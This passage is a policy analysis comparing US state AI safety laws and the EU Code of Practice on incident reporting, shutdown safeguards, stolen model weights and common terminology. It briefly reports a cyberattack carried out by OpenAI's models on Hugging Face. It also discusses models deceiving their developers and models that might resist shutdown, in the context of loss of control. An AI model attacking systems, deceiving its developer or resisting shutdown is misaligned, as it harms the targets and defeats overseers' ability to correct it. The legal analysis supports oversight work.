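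The company might also have violated its framework. If it had promised a particular level of security and hadn't provided it, California could seek a penalty even though the theft wasn't reportable. The state would have a much weaker case if the company had promised only "appropriate" security.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which KQED reported in July 2026, raised a similar problem. The EU Code's five-day list includes cyberattacks. Under the state laws, however, an attack that caused no deaths or injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage would count only if the models had also deceived their developer in the way the laws describe.

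### Naming a technique or an outcome

In 2024 California nearly enacted SB 1047, which would have required developers to have a specific safeguard, the ability to shut a model down completely, before they began training it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill as too burdensome for developers, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). He then convened the working group whose recommendations helped shape SB 53. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* describes the change from SB 1047 to SB 53 as replacing engineering mandates with standardized disclosure.

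A rule that names a technique is easier to enforce because an inspector can, for example, ask to see the shutdown procedure and watch engineers use it. But the procedure might not prevent the harm. SB 1047's shutdown requirement covered only copies of a model that the developer controlled, so it wouldn't have stopped a thief from running stolen weights.

The EU Code defines the same danger by its outcome. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". A developer can try to prevent this with a shutdown procedure, a monitor or a method not yet invented. This rule covers more ways of failing, but somebody has to judge whether people could reliably shut down a model that might resist, and there may be no good test for that.

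The Code combines the two approaches for security. It lists specific measures, but a signatory may replace one with an alternative that achieves the same objective, provided the signatory justifies the choice to the AI Office. This is like a typed link, in that it relates two different safeguards by their shared purpose.

The Code's examples of other safeguards, such as refusal training and staged access, give companies common names for methods they aren't required to use. The safeguards a company chooses only have to be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough against attempts to get around them.

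### Glossaries and standards

The Code's glossary shows how an official text can handle words with several meanings. It uses "risk modelling" to mean working out how a harm could happen, and says it avoids "threat modelling" because that phrase already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. It also says that "model" can mean one version of a model or all the versions that create a risk together, and explains when each meaning applies.

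Some definitions are concrete. "Non-state external threats" are groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. A security team could test its defences against such a group more easily than against Google's "low to medium resourced actors". Other definitions depend on what the industry does. "Best practice" means the methods that developers of these models accept as best, so companies partly set the standard that applies to them.

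Broader efforts to align AI terms have made the most progress on general concepts. The United States and the EU published a joint list of AI terms in 2023 and revised it in 2024, and the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines basic AI concepts. None of the four texts takes its definition of a reportable incident from either document. SB 53's definition of an AI model closely follows the wording of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but its definition of an incident does not.

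The OECD separates an "AI incident", which causes harm, from an "AI hazard", which could plausibly lead to an incident. The distinction would help with stolen weights, since a law could require reports of serious hazards without treating them as harm that has already happened. The European Commission (2025) says in draft guidance on reporting serious incidents that the EU seeks to align with the OECD's framework where possible. The guidance covers high-risk AI systems but not the reporting duty for general-purpose models. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

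The Commission published a reporting template for general-purpose models in November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* explains that the template's fields follow the information the Code requires. The template standardizes how companies describe an incident, but they must first decide whether an event counts as one.

Harmonized standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write to support EU laws, could eventually replace the Code. Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces the AI Act article that lets companies rely on a code until a harmonized standard is published. A company that complies with such a standard is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. Following the Code is useful but not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the wording of a future standard would carry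 more legal weight than the Code's.

American state laws provide another way to align duties. California and New York may accept compliance with a federal rule on incident reporting if it is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" their own. Illinois requires its agency to designate suitable rules, but those rules must also include equivalent independent audits. A federal rule without audits could therefore satisfy California and New York but not Illinois. Officials who make these decisions will be matching one vocabulary to another, and a false match will have legal consequences.

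California's Department of Technology must also recommend any needed updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. "Critical safety incident" isn't among these terms, so the review won't necessarily address the gap for stolen weights. The agencies in New York and Illinois can recommend changes to any part of their laws.

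### Who gains from common terms?

Large developers gain from common terms because they can use one set of documents and procedures in several states. MultiState reports that OpenAI has endorsed the states' shared template as the basis for a de facto national standard. Regulators also gain because they can compare companies and learn from one another's cases.

Combining the states' incident figures won't be simple, even with a shared definition. Each state must publish anonymized, aggregated information about incidents, starting with California in 2027. If one company reports the same incident in all three states, a reader who adds the totals will count it three times and have no names to help spot the duplicates.

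Shared legal terms, like a shared taxonomy, can favour the companies whose practices they describe. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. These laws require little change from developers that already follow that practice.

The case for leaving developers room is that nobody yet knows which safeguards work best. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* presents SB 53 as a way to begin with structured transparency and gather evidence for later rules without freezing the technology. Developers gain the most from this freedom, especially those with vague frameworks. The public may also gain if companies use it to find better protections.

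Compliance costs give developers a financial interest in whether a law is specific or flexible. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said that strengthening its security for testing and training models had taken "substantial engineering work", as Fortune (2026) reported. A law requiring similar security would cost OpenAI less than a competitor that hadn't started, while a flexible law would benefit the competitor.

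The argument for leaving developers discretion is much stronger for safeguards than for incidents. The filter a legislature names as best today may not be the best next year, but a legislature can require developers to report a stolen model without predicting how the technology will change. Developers with very different safety frameworks could also use the same definitions of incidents.

A wide definition also has a drawback. If all unauthorized access counted, companies would have to report an employee who opened the wrong folder, and officials might miss serious thefts among the trivial reports. Lawmakers could limit the reporting duty to cases where a copy leaves the company's control. Companies would then have to report the theft on 3 March without waiting for an injury.
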